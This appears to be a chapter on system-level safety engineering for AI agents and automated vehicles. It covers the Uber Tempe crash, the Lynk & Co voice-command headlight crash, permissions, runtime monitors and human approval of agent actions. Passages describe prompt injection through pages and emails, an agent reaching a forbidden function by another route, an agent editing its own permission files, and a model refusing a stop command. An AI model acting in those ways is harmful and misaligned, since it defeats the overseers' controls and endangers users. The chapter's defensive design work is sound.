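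After that second, the system braked if braking within the limits could still prevent a collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually rather than braking hard to lessen the impact. At the permitted rate, full braking would have taken 1.4 seconds to build up (7 divided by 5), longer than the 1.2 seconds that remained. Removing the one-second delay alone would therefore not have prevented this crash.

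The operator had looked down about six seconds before impact, towards a phone streaming a television show. She looked up about one second before impact, began to steer 0.02 seconds before it, and braked 0.7 seconds after it. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond.

### Tracing the causes at Tempe

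Applying STPA to the Tempe crash can show which questions might have exposed the problem earlier, although hindsight makes any hazard easier to find. Engineers use STPA before an accident and CAST, Leveson's companion method, to investigate one afterwards. In this case, the loss is a death, and the hazard is a car too close to a person to stop. The automated driving system, the operator and Volvo's factory emergency braking could each apply the brakes. Uber was above them in the control hierarchy and chose the software settings, the number of operators and how closely to supervise those operators.

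The first question is what happens if the brake command is missing. Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking while its own system was driving. According to both companies, the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and the brake module had no rule for which command to follow if both systems tried to brake. Either system could work well alone, but putting them in the same car created the conflict. Hazards like this are easy to miss when different companies build the parts. *Accelerating DevSafeOps for Autonomous Driving via Generative-AI and Synthetic Data* (Nouri, 2026) adapts STPA to vehicle development that several companies share.

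Switching off the factory system removed the conflict, but Uber's system did not fully replace it. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Without driver action, the factory braking avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and the system's stated limit for pedestrians was 43 mph, about the car's speed at the time. The British organisation Thatcham Research recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle. The standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

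The command could also be wrong or late. A false alarm might make the car brake hard unnecessarily, and Uber introduced the one-second delay because of this hazard. But suppressing braking is also a command, and one second is too long to suppress it when a collision is 1.2 seconds away. The delay was tolerable only if the operator was already watching the road, because nothing alerted her when it began.

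Uber also had poor feedback about the operator, because supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings from the camera pointed at her. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving on that trip looking down. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one, reasoning that a new tablet made it easy enough for one person to record events while supervising the car.

Each of these decisions had a reason, and each relied on a safeguard that another decision had weakened. The delay in braking relied on the operator paying attention, but Uber had removed the colleague who might have noticed that she wasn't. Switching off the factory braking made the car more dependent on Uber's own system, but Uber had limited how hard that system could brake. The automated driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

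Information also failed to reach the people who needed it. Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely met pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, and the company used motorised dummies to train them for this. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, but the software still could not assign pedestrians outside a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency. It also cited the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December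 2018 with a different design.

| | At the time of the crash | From December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Change of classification | System drops earlier positions | System keeps them |
| Pedestrians away from crosswalks | No goal of crossing | Crossing is a possible goal |
| Emergency braking | Held back for one second | No delay |
| Unavoidable collision | Alert and gradual slowdown | Hard braking to reduce the impact |
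| Limit on how fast braking builds up | 5 m/s³ | 20 m/s³ |
| Volvo's emergency braking | Off during automated driving | On, with separate radar frequencies and rules for priority |
| Supervision | One operator, recordings rarely reviewed | Two operators, and a camera system that sounds a chime if the one driving looks away |

Uber and Volvo solved the radar and priority problems within nine months. In a simulation, Uber ran the crash data through its September 2018 software, which classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. Uber ran this test itself, on a crash it already knew about, so the result is weak evidence of how the software would handle other unusual situations. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, compared with 45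 mph in Tempe.

### A coding agent that runs database migrations

STPA works the same way for a software agent. Suppose an online shop lets a coding agent run database migrations, which are scripts that change a database's structure or contents. An engineer gives the agent a task. The model writes a script and makes a tool call to run it, and the harness passes the script to the database and returns the result.

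The losses include corrupted records and a shop that can't take orders. The hazards include wrong prices in the live database and a database that no longer matches the shop's software. The command to examine is "run this migration".

| Fault in the command | What could happen | A possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | New shop software goes live without the database change it needs, and orders fail | Compaction removed the instruction from the model's context |
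| Wrongly given | The script runs on the live database instead of the test copy | The two connections have similar names |
| Mistimed | The script deletes a column that the old shop software still uses | The model has no feedback about which version is running |
| Stopped too soon | Half the prices are in the new format and half in the old | The harness ends long commands automatically |
| Kept up too long | The script blocks new orders through the busiest hour | Nobody set a limit on how long it may run |

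Tracing the causes of a mistimed command reveals a less obvious hazard. The shop wants to store its prices in cents instead of dollars, so the model writes a script that multiplies every price by 100. The script needs 90 seconds, but the harness waits only 60 and then returns a timeout error to the model. The database still finishes the job, but the model responds to the error by running the script again. A $20 item should now be stored as 2,000 cents, but it is stored as 200,000, and the shop charges $2,000 for it.

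The hazard arises from the feedback between the model and the database. The model can only produce text on its own, and trying again after an error is often sensible. An evaluation of the model might reward it for persisting. The database correctly carried out two valid commands. But "timed out" meant only that the harness had stopped waiting, and the database could still have been working. From this analysis, the builder can derive a constraint to enforce: no migration may run a second time until the system has established whether the first took effect.

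Tools that are harmless separately can also cause harm together. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send email. A user adds an appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease, and the appointment clashes with a work meeting. The agent offers to move the meeting, the user agrees, and the agent's email to colleagues reveals the appointment. No attacker is involved, and the agent needs both the calendar and email to do its job.

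Doshi and colleagues adapt the first step of STPA by listing everyone the agent affects, asking what each person values, and turning each value into a loss. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. This leads to the requirement that notifications leave out private details unless the user authorises them. They then turn the requirement into a precise rule that separate software could enforce, specifying which data may flow into an email. They confine the method to agents with a narrow job because it is hard to write precise safety requirements for an agent that might do anything. The builder of a general coding agent could partly avoid this problem by analysing one permission at a time, as with the migrations.

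Carlucci and colleagues found a timing hazard at a much larger scale. They based their generic company on what AI developers publish about their safeguards, including monitoring with a 30-minute delay. A correct order to stop the agent can come too late if the agent has already finished its changes, much as the operator's braking came too late in Tempe. They also found that the public documents name someone who can widen an AI system's deployment before an audit, but nobody with the matching power to reduce it. They note that a company may have such a person without naming them in public documents.

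### Whether safety belongs to the system or the model

Cases like these support the claim that safety is a property of systems and not of models. Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, makes the claim about advanced AI, drawing on Leveson's work. Put step by step, the argument is:

1. Safety is freedom from intolerable risk, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity.
2. A model's output causes harm only through something else, such as a tool that carries it out or a person who relies on it.
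3. Two systems can therefore contain the same model, producing the same outputs, and carry very different risks.
4. If the risk can change while the model stays the same, facts about the model alone cannot determine the risk.
5. So examining a model alone cannot establish that a system built with it is safe.

Singhal takes the first premise, a definition, from an international standard. The second still holds when text harms a reader directly, with no tool involved, because the reader is then part of the system. The shop illustrates the third. If the harness waits two minutes instead of one, the same model writes the same script and the prices are correct.

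*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) offers further support. It applies STPA to a tool that uses a language model to help with safety analysis, and finds hazards such as an unlogged call to the model and a report emailed with validation errors unresolved. Replacing the model would fix neither. The paper attributes all the hazards it finds to the software around the model, which seems too strong. One of them is a tampered system description that steers the analysis, and how far it does so must depend partly on the model reading it.

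The argument is sound, but it doesn't show that the model hardly matters, though people sometimes take it that way. Replacing the model while keeping the same tools, permissions and people can also change the risk. A more careful model would have checked the shop's prices before running the script again. Examining everything except the model therefore can't establish safety either.

STPA treats a controller's way of making decisions as a possible cause of harm. An engineer can read the rule that led ordinary software to issue a command, but nobody can yet read a language model's decisions from its code, so the analyst has to test the model to learn how it behaves. Some of that behaviour is hard to predict from a diagram. Singhal cites an experiment in which researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on a narrow set of insecure code, after which it gave malicious advice in response to unrelated questions.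 A shop that analysed its own tools and permissions would have had no reason to expect this.

Singhal notes that every copy of a model has the same defects, so a systematic flaw reaches every product that uses the model unless something else catches it. Several safeguards can then fail for the same reason, which is called a common-cause failure. This limits how much a builder gains by having one copy of a model check another. Shared defects also make the model worth examining, because one correction can help every company that uses it.

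Singhal accepts that a model can cause harm and needs built-in safeguards. The remaining disagreement is about where to begin and what counts as evidence of safety. In Singhal's view, AI companies' published safety frameworks mostly check whether a model stays within limits the company chose, which is closer to security than to safety. Singhal acknowledges the main objection, that these frameworks already consider how companies deploy their models and what risk remains. Carlucci and colleagues likewise recommend pairing tests of the model with analysis of the system.

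What a system allows its model to do determines how much depends on the model. A builder can tolerate a fairly unreliable model in an agent that can only read a public timetable and display the result, but much more depends on the model's choices if the agent has a command line on a live server. At Tempe, a perception model that recognised the pedestrian could have helped, and so could leaving Volvo's automatic emergency braking switched on. Uber changed both its perception software and its use of Volvo's braking system after the crash.

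A hazard analysis can also show which model behaviors to test. Before giving the shop's agent access to live prices, the builder should make a migration time out in a test database and see whether the model checks the prices or just reruns the script.

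## Limiting what a model can make the system do

On the night of 25 February 2026, someone in a Lynk & Co Z20, a Chinese electric SUV, asked the car by voice to turn off its reading lights while it was moving along a dark highway. The car turned off its headlights too. According to InsideEVs' *A Software Glitched Turned Off The Lights, Then The Car Crashed*, the driver asked for the headlights back and the voice system responded that the "operation could not be completed". The car then hit a guardrail.

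Lynk & Co apologised the next day and sent an update to its cars. Global Times' *Lynk & Co moves swiftly to fix voice-controlled lighting issue* (2026) quotes the company's promise that drivers can now turn off the headlights only by hand while the car is moving. Some owners already knew of the fault and could remedy it by pulling and holding the high-beam lever, according to Gasgoo's *When Voice Can Turn Off Headlights, Who Controls Safety?* (2026), but a driver who had never heard of this had only seconds to discover it.

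The Z20 let a voice command switch off its headlights at highway speed, but it is not established whether a large language model interpreted the command. Some reports blame AI in general terms, while Zhang Xiang, who heads an association of vehicle engineers, told Global Times that the fault was in voice recognition and control logic. Gasgoo's *Voice command mistakenly switches off headlights during night driving* notes that the Z20 runs software called LYNK Flyme Auto. Geely, the parent company, had launched a version with large AI models and an agent called Eva six months before the crash. ChinaEVHome's *Geely Unveils Flyme Auto 2* (2025) names two other cars as the first to get that version and mentions later updates for existing owners, so the Z20 in the crash may or may not have had it.

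Owners of other cars soon tried similar requests. Internet Info Agency (2026) compared the results by make.

| Make | Turning off the headlights by voice |
|---|---|
| Zeekr | Worked while driving with "turn off all lights", though customer support described it as available only in Park |
| Deepal (S05 model) | Worked while driving with the same words |
| Tesla | The car tells the driver to park first |
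| Xiaomi | Works only in Park |
| XPeng | Works only through a shortcut that the owner has set up |

Ismail (2026), *Driver Crashes After Unintentionally Disabling Headlights With a Voice Command*, reports that most cars blocked a request that named the headlights, but some obeyed a vague request about all the lights. Those cars probably checked the request's wording rather than its effect. A check placed just before the headlight controller would catch both requests, because both end in the same command.

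A builder can prevent this kind of accident in several ways, and the strongest depend on the fewest things working at the moment of danger. A model can't trigger a function it isn't connected to, whatever it outputs, whereas a check on each action has to give the right answer every time.

### Leaving a function unconnected

If the Z20's voice system had been able to control only the cabin lights, a misunderstood command could not have turned off the headlights. This limit would make the system less convenient, and the driver would need another way to control the headlights. Gasgoo links the spread of voice-controlled headlights to carmakers' removal of physical switches. Two weeks before the crash, China's industry ministry had published a draft standard requiring physical buttons for several essential functions, according to Caixin Global's *Smart Car That Mistakenly Turned Off Headlights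 Sparks Safety Debate* (2026).

Carmakers have commercial reasons to connect more functions. Three weeks after the crash, Geely presented an agent called Super Eva. ChinaEVHome's *Geely Deepens AI Partnership with Nvidia* (2026) describes it as deeply integrated with the driving system, chassis and powertrain. A user can ask it to collect a child from school and find a McDonald's on the way. The agent plans the route and the assisted-driving system follows it.

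Leaving a function unconnected doesn't block it if the model can reach it another way. A coding agent with no email tool, for example, may still be able to send email from the command line. The agent's list of tools doesn't show this route, so the first sign of it is usually an effect that none of the listed tools should produce, such as a message in the mail server's records. A builder can look for such routes in advance by asking a test agent to attempt the forbidden action in an isolated copy of the system.

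Telling the model not to use a function is a much weaker limit. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026), which assesses language models in vehicle control, notes that some safety engineers liken plain-text rules for a model to "a fox guarding the henhouse". Such a rule may work most of the time, but it relies on the model to restrain itself.

### Granting the narrowest permission

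The model has to be connected to many functions for the product to be useful. Security engineers therefore apply least privilege, which means giving each program or person only the permissions the job needs, and only for as long as the job lasts. For example, an agent that reports on an online shop's sales needs permission to read the orders, but not the administrator's password, which would also let it delete them.

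A model can be given permission to perform only part of a function. For example, turning headlights on by voice is rarely dangerous, and the driver in the Z20 badly needed to do it. A carmaker could therefore let the model turn the headlights on but require the driver to use a switch to turn them off.

The first guess at which permissions a job requires is often too restrictive. That mistake is easy to see, because the harness logs a refused call and the work stops. The quick fix is to grant a broad permission, and an agent's permissions tend to grow this way. An excessive permission causes no visible problem until something misuses it. To find one earlier, the builder has to compare the permissions the agent holds with those it has used, and ask whether it needs the rest.

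Two narrow permissions can be harmful together, as when the calendar agent revealed a medical appointment by email. The builder therefore has to review all the permissions together, and do so again whenever anyone adds a tool.

### Confining the operating domain

Lynk & Co's update is an interlock, a mechanism that blocks an action unless a set condition holds, in this case that the car is stationary. The same kind of limit keeps a coding agent within one folder or a test database, and a robotaxi on streets its maker has mapped.

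Engineers can sometimes calculate where the boundary should be. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, describe an earlier design, Perception Simplex, that uses a conventional lidar algorithm alongside the learned perception. The algorithm is certain to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x if

y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. A distant obstacle has to be taller than a near one for detection to be certain. If h is the height of the smallest obstacle that matters, the car can count on seeing it only within (h − b)/k, so it must travel slowly enough to stop within that distance.

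Suppose the guaranteed distance is 40 metres, the system reacts in half a second, and the brakes slow the car by 6 metres per second every second. The highest safe speed is then about 43 mph. If the guaranteed distance falls to 20 metres, the highest safe speed falls to about 29 mph.

Users will complain when an interlock delays them by refusing something harmless. It is more dangerous for an interlock to allow an action because it has the wrong information about the conditions. A faulty signal could indicate Park while the car is rolling, or a configuration file could give the live database the test database's name. The log would then show a permitted action in permitted conditions, so someone would have to check it against a separate record, such as wheel speed or the database's own log, to discover the mistake.

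### Making actions reversible

A builder can let a model act while keeping the ability to undo what it does. A coding agent can work on a copy of the code, and engineers can merge its changes later. A customer-service agent can mark records as deleted while the database keeps them for another month, or place emails in an outbox that holds them for ten minutes. These measures take storage and effort, and the email delay will annoy a customer waiting for a password reset.

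An undo is useful only if someone notices the mistake in time and can correct it by a means that doesn't share the fault. When the Z20's voice system switched off a light, the action seemed easy to reverse. The car crashed because the driver had only seconds to respond and tried to turn the light back on through the same voice system.

Undoing a mistake can also destroy good work. If the shop restores last night's database to remove wrong prices, it loses today's orders. Neither this problem nor an incomplete backup is apparent until someone tries to restore the data, so engineers need to rehearse a restoration before they rely on the backup.

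### Replacing a dangerous action at run time

A robotaxi's planner has to control the steering and brakes, often where a mistake would be irreversible, so the remaining way to limit it is a runtime check. The best-known design for such a check is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) explains that the first purpose of Simplex was to let engineers try out new, complex controllers on safety-critical machines.

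The Simplex architecture lets engineers use a high-performance controller that nobody can fully verify. It adds a simple safe controller that engineers can verify and a monitor that switches control between the two. In a car, the high-performance controller might be a learned planner and the safe controller a program that brakes to a stop. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the aim as limiting the learned controller's authority, so that it operates freely only while the conditions for safety hold.

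The monitor's main task is to switch to the safe controller early enough to prevent a crash. With the brakes and reaction time from the example above, a car travelling at 45 mph needs about 44 metres to stop. If there is a stationary truck 60 metres ahead, the planner can keep control, because it may be about to change lanes. Once the gap is down to 44 metres, the safe controller has to take over. If the monitor detected the danger only at 35 metres, the safe controller could no longer prevent the crash. So the monitor has to check both that the next step is safe and that a safe action will still be available after it.

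Bansal and colleagues add a second chance for the planner:

1. The planner proposes an action.
2. The safety layer tests it against a set of constraints and allows it if it passes.
3. If it fails, the safety layer sends the constraints to the planner and asks for another proposal.
4. If the new proposal passes, the car carries it out. Otherwise the safety layer substitutes its own safe action.

They prove that this procedure always ends in a safe action, since every route through the steps ends with either an action that passed the test or the safe one. The proof assumes that the test never passes a dangerous action and that the safety layer operates within its stated limits. It also assumes that the car starts in a state with a safe action available and that each safe action leads to another such state. Most of the engineering work is in making these assumptions hold in difficult conditions,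 such as on a wet road with a worn sensor.

A coding agent's harness follows nearly the same steps when it rejects a tool call and lets the model try again. Its final fallback is to do nothing, whereas a moving car would continue at the same speed if its system did nothing. Doing nothing is usually safe for a coding agent, but not if the agent has already converted half the shop's prices to the new format.

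A check that can only block a model's commands doesn't help when the model refuses to stop the vehicle, so the system also needs a safe controller that can brake by itself. Feakins and colleagues found such a refusal when they tested four language models in Talk2Drive, an open-source program that transcribes a driver's speech, gives it to a language model and runs the resulting command on the vehicle. They used 30 spoken commands covering highways, intersections and parking, and one model refused an instruction to stop. Some models took many seconds to respond, which is another reason to keep both the check and the safe controller simple and fast.

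Even a correct check makes the system less capable. Perception Simplex can respond only with a full stop, and Bansal and colleagues report that its caution can slow a car considerably even when the learned perception has made no mistake. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026) explain one cause in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. Engineers certify a set of states from which the safe controller can recover, and the high-performance controller has to stay inside it. If they can certify only some of the recoverable states, the monitor intervenes too soon. Jäger and colleagues enlarge the set by giving a mobile robot several safe controllers and choosing among them according to the circumstances. Checks that adjust an action instead of replacing it can chatter, meaning that the correction switches rapidly on and off, which passengers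 would feel as jerky driving.

A series of individually safe actions can also end badly. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that most checks of this kind cover collisions and road edges, but not whether the vehicle can still complete its route, avoid restricted areas and stay within its budget. A rule that lets an agent refund up to $50 at a time has the same gap. A thousand refunds of $40 would all pass, and the shop would lose $40,000 unless the rule also limited the running total.

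### When the check and the planner make the same mistake

Suppose a perception model fails to detect a pedestrian. The planner receives a list of objects without her and plans a path through the place where she is standing. If the check on that path uses the same list, it finds no obstacle and approves the path. The check has worked as designed, and the log shows a normal approval.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, make this argument in general terms. Engineers can build the check by traditional methods and verify it thoroughly, but it simulates the proposed action in a model of the surroundings. If that model comes from machine learning, its accuracy is uncertain, and so is the check's result.

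Suppose the planner's perception misses one pedestrian in 10,000, and a check with a separate sensor misses one in 1,000. If the two fail independently, both miss the same pedestrian once in 10 million cases. If the check instead reads the planner's list, it misses every pedestrian the planner misses, so the rate stays at one in 10,000. With real sensors, the rate falls somewhere between these two, because darkness or heavy rain can affect several sensors at once.

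Current robotaxi designs also appear to fall between these extremes. The foundation model behind Waymo's planner also produces signals for the separate onboard layer that checks each trajectory. Waymo says the model's readable objects and road features can be used to check safety while the car drives. Agarwal notes that GM's guardrails can use the same tracks and maps as the trajectory generator.

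Such checks can still catch many errors. They will reject a trajectory that demands an impossible turn, or one that crosses a kerb that the perception model has correctly located, whatever else the model has missed. But they cannot account for an object that is missing from all the data they receive. Neither company's description specifies how much independent sensing its check has, so an assessor should ask.

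The first remedy Bloomfield and Rushby consider is a very simple guard with its own sensor, similar to automatic emergency braking. It might use radar and the physics of braking, and cover only one danger, such as "forward collisions on highways at less than 80 mph". Because the guard's job is so limited, engineers can provide strong evidence that it works.

Safety standards have traditionally barred the safety layer from using machine-learning output at all. Bansal and colleagues argue for an exception. They let the safety layer use learned lane detection, because lane detection and obstacle detection don't depend on each other's results. The safety layer could then avoid stopping for an object outside the car's lane. However, the two kinds of detection may use the same sensor, and mud on it could affect both.

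### False alarms

A simple guard with its own sensor will sometimes brake unnecessarily, because it can't distinguish a cardboard box from a concrete block and doesn't take into account that the planner was about to steer around the object. Hard braking can itself cause a rear-end collision.

Even a very accurate check produces many false alarms because it runs so often. A check that examines ten trajectories a second makes 36,000 decisions in an hour. If one decision in a million is a false alarm, each car brakes needlessly about once every 28 hours of driving. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 14 hours a day would brake needlessly about 500 times a day, and real emergencies that the planner missed might be far rarer.

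The engineers who review these events therefore see mostly false alarms, along with complaints from passengers. They can raise the threshold, wait for a second detection, or limit how hard the car brakes. Each change reduces the false alarms or the complaints, but it also makes the check slower or less effective in a real emergency. Uber made this kind of change when it added a one-second delay before emergency braking in the car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe.

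A drop in interventions is a warning sign if the planner has not improved. Before relaxing a check, a builder can replay every recorded case in which the check correctly intervened and count how many the relaxed version would miss or catch too late.

It is better if the emergency guard has to intervene less often. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest placing a second learned system between the planner and the guard. In their example, the planner identifies a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. Without the second system, the guard would brake hard at the last moment. The second system detects only an unidentified object and has the car change lanes earlier as a precaution. Nobody has to prove that this system is safe, because the guard still backs it up. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that it is difficult to show how much this kind of diversity helps in a particular case.

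### Text that a model mistakes for instructions

Checks and permissions also have to allow for the possibility that the model may follow instructions in a file it reads. The builder's instructions, the user's requests and file contents all reach the model in one long input. The harness can label each part, and developers train models to give the builder and user priority. But the same network processes all of it, and nothing guarantees that the model will treat a file only as information. Language models have no separation as firm as that in conventional software, which can send a database the command and the data separately so that the database never executes the data.

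A sentence on a web page, in an email or in a bug report can change what an agent does next. Security engineers call it prompt injection when someone plants such text on purpose, and Feakins and colleagues list it among the risks of putting language models in control of vehicles. Text can also mislead an agent by accident, for instance if the agent reads old setup notes and carries out a step that no longer applies.

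Users ask agents to follow the steps in a README file, so a builder can't solve the problem by having the model ignore all instructions in what it reads. Driving has the same difficulty. A car has to obey a stop sign at the roadside, but it should not obey a picture of one on an advertisement or a sign lying in the back of a truck. A vision-language model adds to the risk because it can read whole sentences as well as recognise shapes.

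Training and filters make such mistakes rarer, but an attacker can keep trying different wording. Builders should therefore set permissions on the assumption that a stranger's text will one day determine a tool call. For each permission, they can ask what the author of any page or email the agent reads could do with it. An agent that reads strangers' messages, has access to private files and can send data out could leak those files. Removing any one of those abilities closes that route. If the agent also keeps notes between sessions, a planted instruction may remain after the task in which the agent read it.

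A second language model that reads the same page is a weak check, because the same words may mislead both. Ordinary code that refuses to send data to an unknown address works the same way whatever the page says. In a car, the builder could let the model's reading of signs lower the speed but not raise it above the map's limit or override the trajectory check. An attacker's sign could still make the car stop in an unsafe place.

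### Permissions for a car's voice assistant

A voice assistant has to interpret requests from anyone within earshot. Tesla's *Voice Commands* lists wiper speed, navigation and phone calls among the things people can control by voice, and passengers can give commands too. Tesla's *特斯拉车机语音助手使用条款*, the terms of use for its voice assistant in China, warns that generative AI may not fully understand a vaguely worded request. The permissions below are designed for an assistant that will sometimes misunderstand and may be taking commands from a child.

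| Function | Permission | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reading lights, music, cabin temperature | Any time | Mistakes are minor and easy to reverse |
| Headlights on | Any time | The driver may need them urgently |
| Headlights off | Only in Park | Darkness can cause a crash before anyone can correct the mistake |
| "All lights" off | Cabin lights only, unless in Park | Vague requests got past the checks in some cars |
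| Wipers | Faster at any time, off only in Park | The driver may lose sight of the road in heavy rain |
| Navigation | Can change the route, but cannot engage assisted driving | A wrong turn costs minutes, while engaging the system changes the driver's job |
| Messages | Can read them aloud, with no access to other functions while doing so | Strangers write some of them |
| Doors and tailgate | Only in Park | A passenger or luggage could fall out |
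| Steering, brakes, gears, emergency braking settings | Not connected | The driver already has direct controls, and a misheard word could be fatal |

The controllers for the lights, wipers and doors should enforce the Park conditions themselves. A check inside the assistant would miss requests from other sources, such as a phone app the carmaker may add later.

### Permissions for a coding agent

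The next set is for an agent that maintains the online shop's software and prepares its database migrations.

| Function | Permission | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read code | The shop's project, without passwords or keys | The agent could leak anything it can read |
| Edit code | A separate copy that engineers merge | They can discard bad changes |
| Run commands | A sandbox with no open internet access | A command line otherwise gives the agent everything its account can do |
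| Install packages | From a list the shop has vetted | A package can run its own code during installation |
| Read web pages and bug reports | A separate session with no private files and no command line | Outsiders write them, and may include instructions |
| Test database | Read and change, using invented customers | Engineers can reset it, and it holds no private data |
| Live database | Not connected. A separate program runs approved migrations | That program can refuse to repeat a migration until it knows whether the first one took effect |
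| Email to customers | Drafts only | Nobody can recall a sent email |
| The agent's own permissions, checks and logs | Not connected | Changing them could remove every other limit |

The separate reading session slows the work somewhat, because it has to pass its findings to the session that edits the code. If it passes them as a free-form summary, the summary could include a hostile instruction. A form with fixed fields, such as the error code and the affected page, leaves less room for one, but the editing session should still keep its narrow permissions.

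If the harness stores its settings as files in the project folder, an agent allowed to edit any file in that folder can also edit its own permissions. The builder has to keep those files somewhere the agent can't write.

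## Deciding which of a software agent's actions a person approves

Permissions block some of an agent's actions entirely. The builder still has to decide which of the remaining actions a person sees, and whether the person sees them before or after they happen. The online shop's coding agent might take hundreds of actions in one afternoon, from reading a file to writing a script for the live database.

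A person can approve every action before it runs, approve only the consequential ones, watch the agent and interrupt it, or review the finished work. Many developers combine these methods. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. In the survey, 69.2% reported interrupting or redirecting agents mid-task, 52.3% checking the result at the end, 30.8% reviewing changes step by step, and 40.2% letting an agent run with little active monitoring.

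The builder also has to choose how much a person approves at once. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes products in which the user approves a plan instead of each step. This fits how people already divide work with agents. In about 400,000 Claude Code sessions analysed in Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. However, a plan to convert prices to cents doesn't show whether the script will run twice and convert them again, so dangerous steps still need their own check.

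### A rule for choosing

The right method depends on how severe a mistake would be, whether anyone could reverse it, how fast the harm would follow, and whether the reviewer can tell a good action from a bad one. A builder can take each kind of action through these rules in order and stop at the first that fits:

1. If someone can undo the action completely and cheaply, let the agent take it, and review the result before anyone relies on it.
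2. If nobody can undo it but a mistake would cost little, let the agent take it, cap the total and check a sample.
3. If serious harm would build up slowly enough for a watcher to stop it, watch and interrupt.
4. If serious harm would follow faster than that, require approval beforehand from someone who can judge the request.
5. If nobody available can judge it, withhold the permission.

The third rule requires that a person be able to notice a problem, decide what to do and stop the agent before serious harm occurs. Suppose an engineer needs 20 seconds to notice a faulty price migration, 20 to decide and 5 to stop it. If the script takes 90 seconds to run, half the prices could be wrong by then, so the engineer has to approve the script before it runs.

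| Action by the shop's agents | Result of a mistake | Oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Edit code in a separate copy | Engineers discard the change | Review before merging |
| Refund a customer $40 | The shop loses $40 | Daily cap, with a check of a sample |
| Send a shipping notice to each of 5,000 customers, one a second | Confusion that grows with each message | Watch the first messages and interrupt |
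| Migrate the live database | Wrong prices within seconds | An engineer approves the script and its test results |
| Change how the shop encrypts customer data | A leak that nobody can reverse | No permission until the shop has a reviewer who understands encryption |

Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, likewise recommend putting checkpoints before actions that are consequential or hard to reverse. A checkpoint after a payment, for example, comes too late to stop it. They also recommend checkpoints where uncertainty is high or the action affects other people. They examined 63 public papers and documents about agents and found that only six clearly showed where the checkpoints were, and only two clearly showed how to recover from a mistake. The companies may have controls that they don't describe, but an assessor will usually have to ask them.

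Builders can easily overestimate a reviewer's ability to judge an agent's work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers completed short Python tasks with a coding agent. On some tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the supplied checks didn't detect, and the programmers knew these checks covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of the 71 defects. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

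Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners fixed 17%, though the groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The shop should therefore choose an approver who knows databases over one who just uses agents a lot, and it shouldn't treat the approver's confidence as evidence that the code is correct.

The reviewer also needs to know what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains. A useful prompt for the shop's migration would show the database, the number of records that will change, a few prices before and after, and how to undo the change.

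A refusal can be ambiguous too. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several of an agent's requests. The agent then stopped asking and continued with another approach, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether that approach was consistent with the refusals. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users distinguish between refusing one action, such as reading a password file, and ruling out any approach that needs the password.

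### How people supervise agents in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, used two sets of records. The first came from Claude Code, where Anthropic could follow whole sessions. The second was a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made through the service that other companies use to build products on Claude. This sample covered many more kinds of product, but Anthropic had to analyse each call in isolation. To protect privacy, Claude classified the records, and researchers could not inspect them by hand.

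Anthropic measured the length of Claude Code's turns, meaning how long it worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months. The rise continued smoothly through several model releases, so Anthropic argues that better models alone don't explain it. The figure then fell somewhat from mid-January, as the number of users doubled.

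Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets these figures to mean that as people gain experience, they move from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary.

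That interpretation is plausible, but there are others. Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some new users may not have found the setting yet. Experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. The figures also cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have worked this way from the start.

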